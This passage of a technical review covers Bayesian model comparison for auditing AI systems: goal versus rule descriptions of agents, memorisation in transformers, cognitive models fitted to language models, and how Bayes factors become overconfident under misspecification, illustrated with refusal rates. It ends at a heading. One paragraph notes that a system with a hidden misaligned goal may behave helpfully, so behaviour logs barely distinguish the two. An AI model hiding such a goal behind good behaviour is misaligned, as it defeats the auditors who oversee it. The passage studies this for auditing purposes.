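Researchers have seldom calculated a full marginal likelihood for rival accounts of how an AI system behaves. One study did so for a toy agent in a maze. Later work on transformers and language models has used substitutes, such as BIC, leave-one-out prediction or a complexity penalty based on file compression.

### A goal or a set of rules

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) asked when a goal describes a system better than rules that turn each input into an action. The two descriptions are about equally simple for a thermostat. But a rule-based description of the network that chose moves in the Go program AlphaGo would be a long list of weights, while the goal-based description, "it wants to win", is very short.

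The test system is a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenter picks the moves, so the test shows how the method handles known behaviour rather than what a trained AI does.

Under the rules, each move depends only on the previous move and on what lies directly ahead, which gives 24 possible contexts. Every context has its own unknown probabilities for the four moves, with a uniform prior. If the system made move $i$ in context $c$ a total of $T_{c,i}$ times, and visited that context $T_c$ times, then

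$$P(D \mid \text{rules}) = \prod_{c} \frac{3!\,\prod_{i=1}^{4} T_{c,i}!}{(T_c+3)!}$$

Under the goals, the system is heading for one of the balloons. It makes a best move towards balloon $u$ with some unknown probability, also uniform in advance, and otherwise makes one of the other moves. With $T_u^+$ best moves out of $T$,

$$P(D \mid \text{goals}) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{u} \frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{T_u^+}} \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{m_{u,t}}$$

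If the move at time $t$ is a best move, $m_{u,t}$ is the number of equally good best moves. Otherwise, it is the number of moves that are not best. The two descriptions have equal prior probability.

The table gives negative log likelihoods in nats, so lower is better. The last column shows the score for guessing uniformly among the four possible moves, where the paper states the total number of moves.

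| Behaviour | Rules | Goals | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 moves | 18.0 | 37.5 | 34.7 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | |
| Reaching a balloon by a detour, 66 moves | 83.5 | 72.0 | 91.5 |
| Turning at walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | |
| Changing goal midway, fixed goals only | 64.5 | 92.1 | |
| Changing goal midway, switching allowed | 64.5 | 30.3 | |
| Random moves, 100 moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | 138.6 |

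Circling favours the rules because a small loop has only four contexts, each always followed by the same move. If the system meets each context six or seven times, the formula gives 18.1 nats in their favour. The straight path favours a goal by about 940 to 1. The detour, though longer than the shortest route of 36 moves, favours it by nearly 100,000 to 1 because a longer path supplies more evidence. For turning at walls, the paper reports a log posterior of 17.2 nats against the goals, but its own likelihoods imply 25.5, and both figures strongly favour the rules.

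When the system changed its goal midway, the rules led by 27.7 nats as long as each goal had to last for the whole path. Psychologists had already noted that people often change goals, so Orseau and colleagues added a prior that allows a switch at move $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$. This prior penalises a switch at move 40 by about 5 nats, but allowing switches still improved the goals' score on this path by 62 nats, which put them 34.2 nats ahead. The rules had led earlier because the hypotheses did not include a change of goal. Orseau and colleagues did not let the rules change in the same way, so the size of the new lead depends partly on how they specified the rules. The rules were also limited to the cell ahead, while the goals used the system's position on the whole map.

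On the random moves, the rules have a posterior probability of 0.92, but guessing scores better than both the rules and the goals. If guessing were a third candidate with equal prior probability, its posterior probability would be 95%, compared with just under 5% for the rules and 0.4% for the goals. The 0.92 is also doubtful because the published counts for each context, which reproduce the rules' score exactly, add up to only 99 moves. If the goals' score covers all 100, including the missing move in the rules' score lowers the rules' probability to 0.75.

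Held-out squared error would have shown that both the rules and the goals predict worse than uniform guessing, even without a uniform candidate in the comparison. Summed over the four possible moves, the squared error of a uniform guess is 0.75. Rules fitted to the published counts would have an expected error of about 0.79 on further random moves in the same contexts, because the patterns they picked up by chance would not recur. The goals, with their best-fitting error rate of about 0.6, would have an expected squared error between 0.76 and 0.78. Held-out error would therefore rank the goals above the rules, whereas the model evidence ranked the rules higher.

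The held-out test's result for the change of goal would depend on how the moves were split. If an auditor fitted fixed goals to the first part of the path and tested them on the second, the predictions would go from good to bad at a particular move, which would suggest that the goal had changed there. If the auditor chose the test moves at random, the good and bad predictions would average out to a mediocre score that made the change harder to see.

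Orseau and colleagues regard the final probability as subjective because it depends on the observer's prior knowledge. It also depends on the choice of description language. If the prior covers every computable rule and favours short programs, one of those rules is a program that plans towards a goal. The evidence for goals over rules can then never exceed a limit set by the length of that planner's description, however long the system is observed. A prior that also penalises computing time weakens this limit, but Orseau and colleagues warn that almost everything may then look like an agent, because the computing time used to plan towards goals is not penalised. They suggest doubling the penalty on the length of the goal's description to compensate.

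*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a network's internals. An auditor can still accept the comparison as a choice between two stated models, as long as the result isn't read as proof that the system has a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a capable system with a misaligned objective may behave well because doing so is useful to it. The goal "be helpful" and a hidden goal could then assign nearly the same probabilities to every action in the log, which would make behaviour weak evidence for choosing between them.

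### Memorising or generalising during training

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies small transformers, the type of network behind language models, each trained on sequences from a fixed set of $D$ tasks. In one setting, every sequence consists of balls drawn from one of $D$ urns, and the network has to predict the next ball. The other settings are linear regression and classification.

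They compared the networks' outputs with those of two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor $M$ knows the training urns and works out which of them probably produced the sequence. The generalising predictor $G$ ignores those urns, counts how often each type of ball has appeared and adds one to every count. It therefore works equally well on urns that the network never saw. Their theory is that a network's output is a weighted average of the two:

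$$h = \sigma(\eta)\,M + (1-\sigma(\eta))\,G$$

$$\eta(N,D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of training steps and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training data. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the compressed sizes, in bits, of each predictor's code and stored data. The loss term acts as a log Bayes factor and the complexity term as the log prior odds. The exponent $1-\alpha$ allows for a network that uses additional data less and less. The memorising predictor takes its urns as known instead of averaging over possible urns, so its likelihood contains no Occam factor for learning them, and the complexity term has to supply that penalty.

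The formula explains why some networks generalise early in training and memorise later. The generalising predictor is usually simpler, so it dominates until the memorising predictor's lower loss has added up. Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the time of the change:

$$N^*(D) = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta})}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the training time before memorisation takes over.

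In this theory, training behaves like a comparison of evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues tested the theory's predictions, but did not calculate a marginal likelihood for it as an account of the networks. They ran the test for 72 combinations of setting, network width, sequence length and task dimension, each with 11 training runs in which $D$ ranged from 4 to 4,096. They fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ on 80% of the grid of training times and task counts, and held out the other 20%. Their method needs only these three parameters, whereas an earlier method that fits a separate weight for every cell of the grid would often need more than 900.

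Averaged over the tests, the theory explained 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions for regression and agreed with 92% of their predictions for classification. For the urns, the rank correlation was 0.97. The predicted weight on memorising correlated at 0.98 or more with a direct measure of how close each network was to $M$ rather than $G$. This comparison is the more demanding test, because with many tasks the two predictors give similar outputs, so almost any weighting fits.

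The held-out cells may be an easy test. If they are scattered across the grid, most have neighbours from the same training run in the fitting set, much like splitting samples of one prompt between fitting and testing. Holding out complete runs would show whether the formula predicts behaviour for a new number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues came closer to this in their longest experiments, which trained networks on 256 and 512 urns for 2 million and 10 million steps instead of the usual 100,000. As predicted, the time before memorisation took over grew faster than the number of tasks, but the last two networks changed more slowly than the formula implied. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute the delay to their schedule for lowering the learning rate.

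The theory also applies only where these two predictors are good candidates. Wurgaft and colleagues excluded early training, when neither predictor nor any mixture of the two matches the network well. They chose the cut-off by how well the best mixture fitted, which guarantees a reasonable match in the remaining data. Two candidates may be too few for more complicated tasks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares four Bayesian predictors, two memorising and two generalising, and finds that the best predictor on training sequences can change as the number of tasks or the sequence length grows.

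The complexity measure is the weakest part. The size of compressed Python code is only a rough guide to how easily a transformer can implement a predictor, and it leaves out the libraries that the code calls. In three classification conditions, the formula put too little weight on memorising a small number of items. Wurgaft and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the size of the generalising predictor's code by five, a number they chose by hand after seeing the misfit. Good agreement in those conditions therefore only weakly supports the theory.

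They also showed that removing any of the three parameters makes the fit worse, but this only compares the theory with simpler versions of itself. A useful rival would be a plain logistic curve in $\ln N$ and $\ln D$, which also has three parameters but makes no use of loss or complexity. If it predicted the held-out runs equally well, the theory's close fit would be little evidence for the proposed trade-off.

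### Cognitive models of language models

Psychologists have long fitted models of learning and strategy to people's choices, and researchers now fit them to language models' choices too. They usually fit every model to each participant by maximum likelihood, use $-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{BIC}$ as an approximate log evidence, and estimate how often each model is the best one in the population. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) applies this method to human participants. Many papers report the result as a protected exceedance probability, which is the probability that a model is the most common one, reduced to allow for the possibility that all the models are equally common.

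*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* uses this approach for rock-paper-scissors. The opponents were programs that reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead. The study stitched together three separate 40-round games to make each language-model participant. The main candidates were:

- fictitious play, which tracks how often the opponent makes each move and responds to that
- ToMk, which reasons several steps ahead and adjusts its confidence in each level by a rule of thumb
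- CHASE, which instead updates its beliefs about the opponent's level by Bayes' rule

The model comparison favoured CHASE for people and for DeepSeek with an ordinary prompt, with a protected exceedance probability of 1.00 in both cases. When DeepSeek was prompted to predict the opponent's move first, the comparison favoured fictitious play, with a probability of 0.99. For GPT-5 it favoured ToMk, with a probability of 1.00, which the study describes as a "unanimous preference".

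That description overstates the result, because the protected exceedance probability would still round to 1.00 if two thirds of 188 participants clearly followed one model and one third clearly followed another. For GPT-5, CHASE and ToMk fitted the choices equally well before any penalty. CHASE has five parameters and ToMk has three, so over 120 rounds BIC penalises CHASE by an extra 4.8 nats per participant, or about 900 nats for all 188. The conclusion about whether GPT-5 updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule or by a rule of thumb therefore depended on this penalty. The study still used CHASE to estimate what GPT-5 believed about its opponents, because the other models don't provide such estimates.

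Held-out prediction would probably have shown a near tie. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which estimates performance on new data, subtracts one nat per parameter from the maximised log-likelihood. By that estimate, ToMk would lead by 2 nats over 120 new choices, or less than 0.02 nats per choice. A more informative test would be to fit both models to choices against two opponents and predict the choices against the third, since the models differ in how they assume a player adapts.

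The same study used approximate leave-one-out prediction instead of BIC for a second game, in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect, over 150 rounds. The candidates were learning from rewards, fictitious play, influence play (which also considers how one's own choices affect the opponent), and a fixed probability of working with no learning. Influence play beat the fixed probability by 1,153 nats (standard error 40) for GPT-5. For people it led by only 60 nats, or about 0.006 nats per choice (standard error of the total 26). The fixed probability was a useful baseline because no learning model beat it for Gemini with an ordinary prompt.

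The standard errors for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini are probably too small, because each group consisted of about 50 near-identical copies run at temperature 0 against the same program.

A good predictive score also failed to guarantee realistic behaviour. With an ordinary prompt, DeepSeek chose to work in 1.4% of rounds, and a model that learns from rewards beat one with a fixed probability of working by 100 nats. When the winning model generated its own choices, it worked in 66% of rounds. GPT-4.1 worked in 4.8% of rounds, and its winning model in 59%. Squared error on the next choice would not have revealed the problem either. For DeepSeek, a constant prediction of 1.4% has an error of only 0.014, and a model that is given the real history before each prediction cannot drift away from that history. The auditor would have to compare whole simulated games with real ones.

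Other studies show how easily population figures can change. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), BIC favours a model that takes the other party's interests into account for 53% of language-model agents and 68% of people. The human figure was 90% until the researchers noticed that the published fits stored likelihoods in two formats and recalculated them in a single format. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) compares two models of human brain data. The leading model's protected exceedance probability was 0.62 against its only serious rival, but 0.96 once a clearly worse-fitting null model was added. The null model fitted too poorly for all three to be equally common, so the protective correction almost disappeared. The difference in predictive score between the two serious models did not change, so an auditor who adds a baseline should report that difference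 as well.

### Combining text and images

Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, asked nine language models to estimate lengths, positions, distances and durations. They used AIC to compare several specifications of the models' behaviour. A linear observer answers $wx + b$ when the true value is $x$. A static Bayesian observer takes a weighted average of $x$ and a fixed prior guess, while a sequential one updates its guess from trial to trial. Some variants use a logarithmic scale or rescale the final answer.

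One study compared Bayesian and non-Bayesian models of behaviour by converting each AIC difference into a relative likelihood, $\exp(-\Delta\mathrm{AIC}/2)$. It kept the best variant of each type, separately for behavioural models with and without a logarithmic scale, and averaged the results. The more accurate language models tended to show stronger evidence of Bayesian behaviour.

That evidence is hard to interpret because the static Bayesian observer's answers are a linear function of the true value $x$. With a weight of 0.8 on $x$ and a prior guess of 0.5, it answers $0.8x + 0.1$, the same as a linear observer with slope 0.8 and intercept 0.1. The static Bayesian observer can at best tie with the linear one, so a Bayesian lead must come from another variant, such as the sequential one. That lead may show only that earlier trials affect later answers. There are also more Bayesian variants,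 and taking the best of them gives the Bayesian models an advantage that AIC's penalty doesn't fully remove.

Ma and colleagues recognise that a good fit under fixed conditions is not enough, and give more weight to a test of how behaviour changes when conditions change. An observer who follows Bayes' rule should rely more on prior expectations when an image is blurred or when more past trials are available. The test added a point for each shift in the right direction and subtracted one for each shift in the wrong direction, across five changes in each of three tasks. GPT-5 Mini scored highest, with about 12 out of 15.

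Yet GPT-5 Mini combined text and images poorly. On maze distances, its error was 0.01 with text alone and 0.2 with images alone, on a scale where always answering with the middle of the range gives an error of 1. If the two errors are unbiased and independent, the best weighted average of the text-only and image-only answers gives the image a weight of about 0.25%. When GPT-5 Mini had both inputs, its answers still depended noticeably on the image. The consistency score does not detect this because it records only the direction of each shift, not its size.

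These error figures measure how far the language model's answers are from the truth. To choose between specifications, an auditor needs to know how far each specification's predictions are from those answers. A specification that correctly predicts GPT-5 Mini's mistakes has a low prediction error even when the answers are inaccurate.

Ma and colleagues compared specifications of how Llama-4 Maverick combines text and images. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, fitted Maverick's answers better than any linear combination. A forest can fit its own training data almost exactly, so its better fit is weak evidence unless it is measured on held-out answers. A separate result supports a non-linear strategy. Given both inputs, Llama-4 Maverick was more accurate than the reliability-weighted linear average of its answers to text alone and to images alone.

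## How the evidence becomes overconfident when every candidate is wrong

The candidates in these studies are simplifications, and probably none is exactly true. With enough data, the marginal likelihood still selects the candidate with the smallest KL divergence from the true process. But it can give a posterior probability above 99% to a candidate that is no better than its rival, or even worse.

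### What the evidence selects

Within a single specification, more data moves the parameters towards the values whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Jewson (2026) reviews this result in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* and warns that, when the specification is wrong, the width of the posterior no longer shows how much the estimate would vary between data sets. More data reduces the influence of the prior but generally does not correct the misspecification.

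Chatterjee, Maitra and Bhattacharya (2017), in *A Short Note on Almost Sure Convergence of Bayes Factors*, prove the corresponding result for comparisons. Let $h_k$ be the smallest KL divergence per observation that specification $M_k$ can reach. As the number of observations $n$ grows,

$$\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{p(D \mid M_1)}{p(D \mid M_2)} \;\to\; h_2 - h_1$$

The theorem allows both specifications to be wrong and the observations to depend on one another, as an agent's successive actions do. It requires the average log score at each parameter setting to converge as data accumulate, and the prior to give almost no weight to regions where the convergence is uneven. The prior must also give some weight to settings with a finite divergence. A rule that allows no exceptions fails this last condition if the system ever breaks the rule. When the conditions do not hold, the evidence may favour a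 candidate that is not the closest.

A specification's prior also limits which settings count towards its evidence. *Bayes Factor Consistency* (Chib and Kuffner, 2016) reviews a theorem showing that the specification whose prior gives weight to distributions closest to the truth eventually wins. If the true refusal rate is 0.5, a specification whose prior allows only rates between 0.6 and 1 can get no closer than 0.6, so it eventually loses to one that fixes the rate at 0.45.

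The closest specification may leave out the true cause. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, simulated an outcome that depended on the cube of the fifth of ten correlated predictors, then fitted linear models with at most two predictors. The models with the smallest KL divergence used either predictors 2 and 3 or predictors 7 and 8, and so left out the fifth. An auditor who wants to know which feature of a prompt triggers refusals could be misled in the same way, even with unlimited data.

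### Two wrong claims about a refusal rate

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, illustrate the overconfidence with a fair coin, and the same arithmetic applies to refusals. Suppose a system refuses half of all prompts. One auditor claims that the rate is 0.4 and another that it is 0.6. The claims are equally wrong, with a KL divergence of 0.020 nats per response. Neither has a parameter to tune, so there is no Occam factor. If the system refuses $x$ of $n$ prompts, the odds in favour of 0.6 are

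$$\frac{p(D \mid 0.6)}{p(D \mid 0.4)} = 1.5^{\,2x-n}$$

With 1,000 responses, one claim gets a posterior probability above 99% in 73% of data sets, and which claim it is depends on chance. A posterior near one half would be preferable, since the data cannot favour either claim in the long run. But the posterior lies between 0.01 and 0.99 only if the number of refusals is between 495 and 505, which happens in the other 27% of data sets. Overconfidence becomes more common with more data, as the share of data sets with a posterior in that range falls to 8.8% at 10,000 responses and 0.9% at a million.

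For example, a system with a true refusal rate of 0.5 could easily produce 520 refusals in 1,000 responses. That log favours a rate of 0.6 over 0.4 by 11 million to 1, even though it is about 220,000 times as probable under a rate of 0.5 as under 0.6. As Choi, Spencer and Miller (2026) point out in *Robust model selection using likelihood as data*, a model can get a high posterior probability simply because the alternatives are worse. A high posterior probability therefore doesn't show that the model describes the system well.

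The evidence can also strongly support the worse of two false claims. Yang and Zhu replace 0.4 with 0.42, which is closer to the truth than 0.6. At 1,000 responses, the better claim gets more than 99% of the posterior probability in about 59% of data sets, but the worse one does so in 14.8%. If one of the claims were exactly true, the false one could reach odds of 99 to 1 in at most one data set in 99. With both claims false, the risk of such strong support for the worse one is about 7% at 100 responses, rises to about 15% at 600, and falls to 1.5% at 10,000. Yang and Zhu calculate that it is above 1% for any number of responses from 36 to 11,611.

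They found the same pattern in the problem that prompted their work, inferring how species are related from their DNA. They simulated sequences in which mutation rates varied between sites, then analysed them with a model that ignored this variation. Under that model, the true family tree was slightly less wrong than its rivals. Yet a wrong tree got a posterior probability above 99% in 3.8% of data sets with 1,000 sites and in 16.6% of those with 10,000.

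### Why the odds become so extreme

The log Bayes factor between two fixed claims is a sum with one term per response. If the claims differ by $\Delta$ in KL divergence, and the terms have a standard deviation of $\tau$, then

$$\ln \mathrm{BF} \approx n\Delta \pm \sqrt{n}\,\tau$$

The random part grows with the square root of $n$, while the lead needed for a posterior of 99% stays at 4.6 nats. With enough data, the random part alone usually exceeds 4.6 nats. The systematic part grows faster and eventually dominates, but only if $\Delta$ is not zero. The table shows both parts for 1,000 responses:

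| True rate | Claims | Expected lead of the first claim | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 against 0.4 | 81 nats | 12.6 nats |
| 0.5 | 0.42 against 0.4 | 7.4 nats | 1.3 nats |
| 0.5 | 0.42 against 0.6 | 7.4 nats | 11.5 nats |
| 0.5 | 0.4 against 0.6 | 0 nats | 12.8 nats |

When one claim is true, its expected lead is several times the standard deviation. When both are wrong, the result depends on how much their predictions differ. A claimed refusal rate of 0.42 has the same expected lead over 0.4 as over 0.6. Because 0.42 and 0.4 make similar predictions, an unusual run of refusals hurts both about equally, and 0.42 reliably comes out ahead. Against 0.6, the same run hurts 0.42 and helps its rival, so the expected lead does not reach one standard deviation until about 2,400 responses.

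The theorem of Chatterjee and colleagues does not reveal this problem, because it divides the log Bayes factor by $n$. With 520 refusals, 0.6 leads 0.4 by 16.2 nats. That is only 0.016 nats per response, close to the theoretical limit of zero, but the odds are calculated from the full 16.2 nats.

### The same data with an error bar

An auditor who compares the two claims by squared error finds no clear difference between them. On the log with 520 refusals, the mean squared error is 0.256 for the claim of 0.6 and 0.264 for the claim of 0.4. The difference of 0.008 has a standard error of 0.0063, so it is 1.3 standard errors from zero. Over many such logs, the difference would exceed the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors about 5% of the time.

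The mean log score gives the same answer. The claim of 0.6 leads by 0.016 nats per response with a standard error of 0.013, again a lead of 1.3 standard errors. Over 1,000 responses, this adds up to a log Bayes factor of 16 nats with a standard error of 13. The odds of 11 million to 1 come from exponentiating the 16 and ignoring the 13. The overconfidence comes from reading the sum as the logarithm of a probability ratio when neither claim is true. It does not come from the log score, so switching to squared error would not by itself remove it.

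That reading would be correct if the auditor knew that one of the claims was true. For example, the developer might have set a random switch in the system's code to either 0.4 or 0.6. The odds of 11 million to 1 would then be justified, even though 520 refusals would be very unlikely under either setting.

With claims of 0.42 and 0.6, using the error bar also makes the auditor less likely to choose the worse claim. At 1,000 responses, the worse claim would have a significantly lower squared error in only about 0.5% of data sets, compared with the 14.8% in which it gets a posterior above 99%. But the auditor often reaches no verdict, because the expected difference in squared error is 0.0036, which takes about 9,600 responses to reach 1.96 standard errors.

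Comparisons of reward models can have the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose the difference between two reward models' log scores has a standard deviation of 0.3 nats across comparisons. Over 10,000 comparisons, the total difference then has a standard error of 30 nats. A lead of 30 nats means odds of about 10 trillion to 1, but it is only one standard error from a tie.

### Three types of behaviour

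Yang and Zhu classify what happens to the posterior when a large data set favours neither of two specifications. They call the three outcomes good, bad and ugly:

| Type | Posterior in large data sets | Example with a true refusal rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Settles on one sensible value | "Between 0.4 and 0.6" against "between 0 and 1" |
| Bad | Varies between 0 and 1 from one data set to the next | "Below 0.5" against "above 0.5" |
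| Ugly | Close to 0 or close to 1, at random | "Exactly 0.4" against "exactly 0.6" |

In the good example, both ranges contain the true rate, and the posterior probability of the specification with the narrower range settles at 5/6 because its prior is five times as dense at that rate. In the bad example, both estimates approach 0.5, so the two specifications come to make the same predictions. A strong preference for one of them then does little harm, provided the auditor looks at the estimated rates as well as the posterior. The ugly behaviour occurs when two equally wrong specifications make different predictions at their best settings.

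Underestimating the noise makes extreme posteriors more common. If the auditor assumes the correct variance, the posterior probability of "above 0.5" is below 0.01 or above 0.99 in 2% of data sets. If the true variance is nine times the assumed one, this rises to 44%. An auditor who takes ten samples per prompt, with a correlation of 0.9 between them, and treats them as independent underestimates the variance by about that much.

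The ugly type can also occur when the specifications have free parameters. Yang and Zhu generated measurements with a standard deviation of 1 and compared two specifications that both estimated the mean. One assumed a standard deviation of 2 and the other 0.62, which makes them equally wrong. In large data sets, the posterior again went to 0 or 1 at random. When they reduced the 2 to 1.83, that specification became the better one, but with 100 measurements the other still got a posterior probability above 99% in 5% of data sets. If these were ratings of a system's outputs, the two specifications would tie on squared error in both cases because it doesn't depend on the assumed standard deviation. Using squared error would avoid the false confidence but would not identify the better specification in the second case.

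### When to expect overconfidence

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, calculated how much the log Bayes factor varies between data sets for two linear regressions. The result applies to rewards that are linear in fixed features and fitted to ratings. If both specifications assume noise of standard deviation $s$ and the true noise is $s_*$, the variance is

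$$\mathrm{Var}(\ln \mathrm{BF}) = \frac{s_*^2}{s^2}\cdot\frac{\lVert\hat{\mu}_1-\hat{\mu}_2\rVert^2}{s^2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s_*^2}{s^2}\right)^{2}\lVert H_1-H_2\rVert_F^2$$

Here $\hat{\mu}_1$ and $\hat{\mu}_2$ are the best predictions that each specification can make for the rated outputs. The matrices $H_1$ and $H_2$ turn the observed ratings into fitted ones, and the squared size of their difference measures the flexibility that the specifications do not share. Overconfidence is therefore likely when

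- the specifications approximate the truth in very different ways,
- they are flexible and share little of that flexibility, or
- they underestimate how variable the data are.

Suppose two rewards have ten features each, and the two sets of features are unrelated. The auditor has 500 ratings and wide priors, and the rewards' best predictions typically differ by 0.2 times the assumed noise standard deviation. If the assumed noise is right, the log Bayes factor has a standard deviation of 5.5 nats, already more than the 4.6 nats needed for 99% posterior probability. If the true noise variance is twice the assumed one, the standard deviation rises to 8.9 nats.

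The formula does not directly include how wrong the specifications are, but specifications that are far from the truth can also be far from each other, so the risk of overconfidence is greater when all of them are poor. The risk is smaller when an auditor compares many rewards that differ by only a feature or two, since these share most of their flexibility. The posterior is least trustworthy when auditors compare a few sharply different explanations of a system, such as a hidden goal and a set of habits, as they often do.

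Oelrich and colleagues also tested two published results by resampling the data. A macroeconomics study had compared a standard model of the economy with eight restricted versions, and one version had a posterior probability of 0.99. When the data were resampled 1,000 times, one model received a probability above 0.99 in about 35% of the data sets, but which model it was varied among five. A study of brain scans had concluded with a probability of 1.00 that speech signals enter a network of three brain regions through one particular region, but some resampled data sets conclusively supported a different region. Resampling only approximates collecting new data, but it shows that probabilities of 0.99 and 1.00 greatly overstated how repeatable these conclusions were.

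### Results that contradict each other

For two fixed specifications, Huggins and Miller show that the outcome in large data sets depends on the ratio of the expected lead to its standard deviation, $\eta = \sqrt{n}\,\Delta/\tau$. If $\eta$ is zero, nearly all the posterior probability goes to one specification, and each is equally likely to receive it. Even at $\eta = 2$, nearly all of it goes to the worse specification in about one experiment in 50.

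Two careful auditors can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same system. Suppose the system's true refusal rate is 0.5, and each auditor collects 500 responses to compare the claim that the rate is 0.4 with the claim that it is 0.6. In about 19% of cases, one auditor will be more than 99% sure of 0.4 and the other more than 99% sure of 0.6, though neither has miscalculated. If they then pooled their data, one claim would still get a probability above 99% in nearly half of these cases, and the pooled result would not show that the auditors had disagreed.

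Huggins and Miller found contradictions of this kind in real data on 13 whale species and the hippopotamus. They inferred the family tree under five different models of how genes evolve. For each model, they listed the trees that together held 99% of the posterior probability. The simplest model's list did not overlap at all with the lists from three of the other models, and overlapped by only 0.2% with the list from the fourth. For some models, the two halves of the same genetic data also gave lists with little or no overlap. Each analysis on its own would have looked almost certain. Their proposed remedy, averaging the posterior over resampled data sets, made the results agree much better.

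An auditor runs a similar risk when a seemingly unimportant choice, such as the labelling model or the error allowance, changes between two audits. If the auditor gets a different specification each time, both with near-certainty, the most likely explanation is that neither is right.

### More data, more components

Misspecification can also make the evidence favour ever more complex specifications as data accumulate. Choi and colleagues show this with the velocities of 4,215 galaxies in the Shapley supercluster. They modelled the velocities as a mixture of bell curves. As they included more galaxies, the posterior for the number of curves kept shifting upwards, and at 4,000 galaxies it favoured between 10 and 25. The numbers selected using AIC and BIC also rose.

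Adding another bell curve usually brings the model slightly closer to the true distribution, which is not exactly a mixture of a few such curves. The gain in fit grows in proportion to the number of galaxies, $n$, while the penalty grows only with $\ln n$. This difference in growth, rather than the random part of the log Bayes factor, explains the drift. An extra curve has three parameters, so BIC penalises it by $1.5 \ln n$ nats. With 40 galaxies, the curve has to improve the fit by 0.14 nats per galaxy to outweigh the penalty, but with 4,000 galaxies, 0.003 nats per galaxy is enough.

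*Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) proves that this drift never stops if the assumed shape of the components is even slightly wrong, since the posterior probability of any particular number of them falls to zero as the data grow. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) gives a simple example with data from two skewed clusters. BIC selects far more than two bell curves, because it takes several to reproduce each skewed shape. *Bayesian Variable Selection with the Quasi-Posterior* (2026) notes similar results in time-series models and in regression, where misspecification leads the evidence to favour models with unnecessary predictors.

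The evidence behaves as expected in theory, since the larger mixtures are closer to the truth. But the number of curves shouldn't be read as the number of real groups of galaxies. An auditor could make the same mistake by fitting a mixture to refusal rates to find out how many kinds of prompt a system distinguishes, because the answer would depend partly on the size of the log.

How much each added curve improves the score is more informative than which number of curves scores best. Choi and colleagues estimate each mixture's average log score with its uncertainty, and find that the gain levels off as curves are added. Among mixtures of up to ten curves, eight curves are enough to achieve at least 99% of the best mixture's improvement over a uniform distribution. Held-out squared error would not help choose the number of curves, because the predicted mean is nearly the same for all of these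 mixtures.

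## When the evidence and squared error choose opposite specifications

When every candidate is wrong, the evidence favours the one with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, while squared error favours the one whose predicted means are closest to the true means. These can be different candidates, and when they are, more data will not resolve the disagreement.

Suppose an auditor has ratings of a system's outputs, rescaled so that their true distribution is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Candidate A predicts a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 1. Candidate B predicts a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5. Neither has free parameters, so priors and Occam factors don't affect the comparison.

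| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the truth | 0.045 | 0.153 |
| Expected squared error | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| Predicted share of ratings below −2 (true share 2.3%) | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Share of new ratings inside its 95% interval | 94% | 83% |

Over 100 ratings, A's expected lead on the evidence is 10.8 nats, or odds of about 50,000 to 1, yet B has the lower expected squared error. Each result holds in about 93% of logs of this size, and both are practically certain with thousands of ratings.

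An auditor should use A to estimate how often outputs are very bad or how far ratings will differ from the forecast. B is better for forecasting averages and totals, since A's forecast for the total of 1,000 ratings would be 300 points too high. Neither score can show which account is true, because A has the wrong mean and B has the wrong spread.

### How squared error enters the log score

For a Gaussian specification that assumes the same noise standard deviation $s$ everywhere, squared error is one part of the expected log score. With the sign reversed, so that lower is better, the expected log score is called the log risk:

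$$\text{log risk} = \frac{\text{expected squared error}}{2s^2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi s^2)$$

The log risk is 1.46 for A and 1.57 for B. B makes smaller errors, but it assumes half the variance that A does, so each unit of squared error adds twice as much to its log risk.

The candidate with the lowest squared error also has the lowest log risk if all candidates share the same $s$, or if $s$ is fitted separately for each. In the second case, the best $s^2$ is the candidate's expected squared error, so the log risk becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e \times \text{squared error})$, which increases with squared error. If the variances were fitted this way, A's would be 1.09 and B's 1.00, and B would lead by about 4 nats over 100 ratings. When the two scores disagree about Gaussian specifications, the auditor should therefore check whether the noise levels were fixed in advance.

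In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) found that the evidence can favour specifications that predict badly, even for linear rewards with an adjustable noise level. The formula seems to make the evidence a safe guide to squared error in this case, because the parameter setting with the smallest KL divergence also predicts the mean best, and its noise level matches the size of its squared errors.

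### Half the points on the true line

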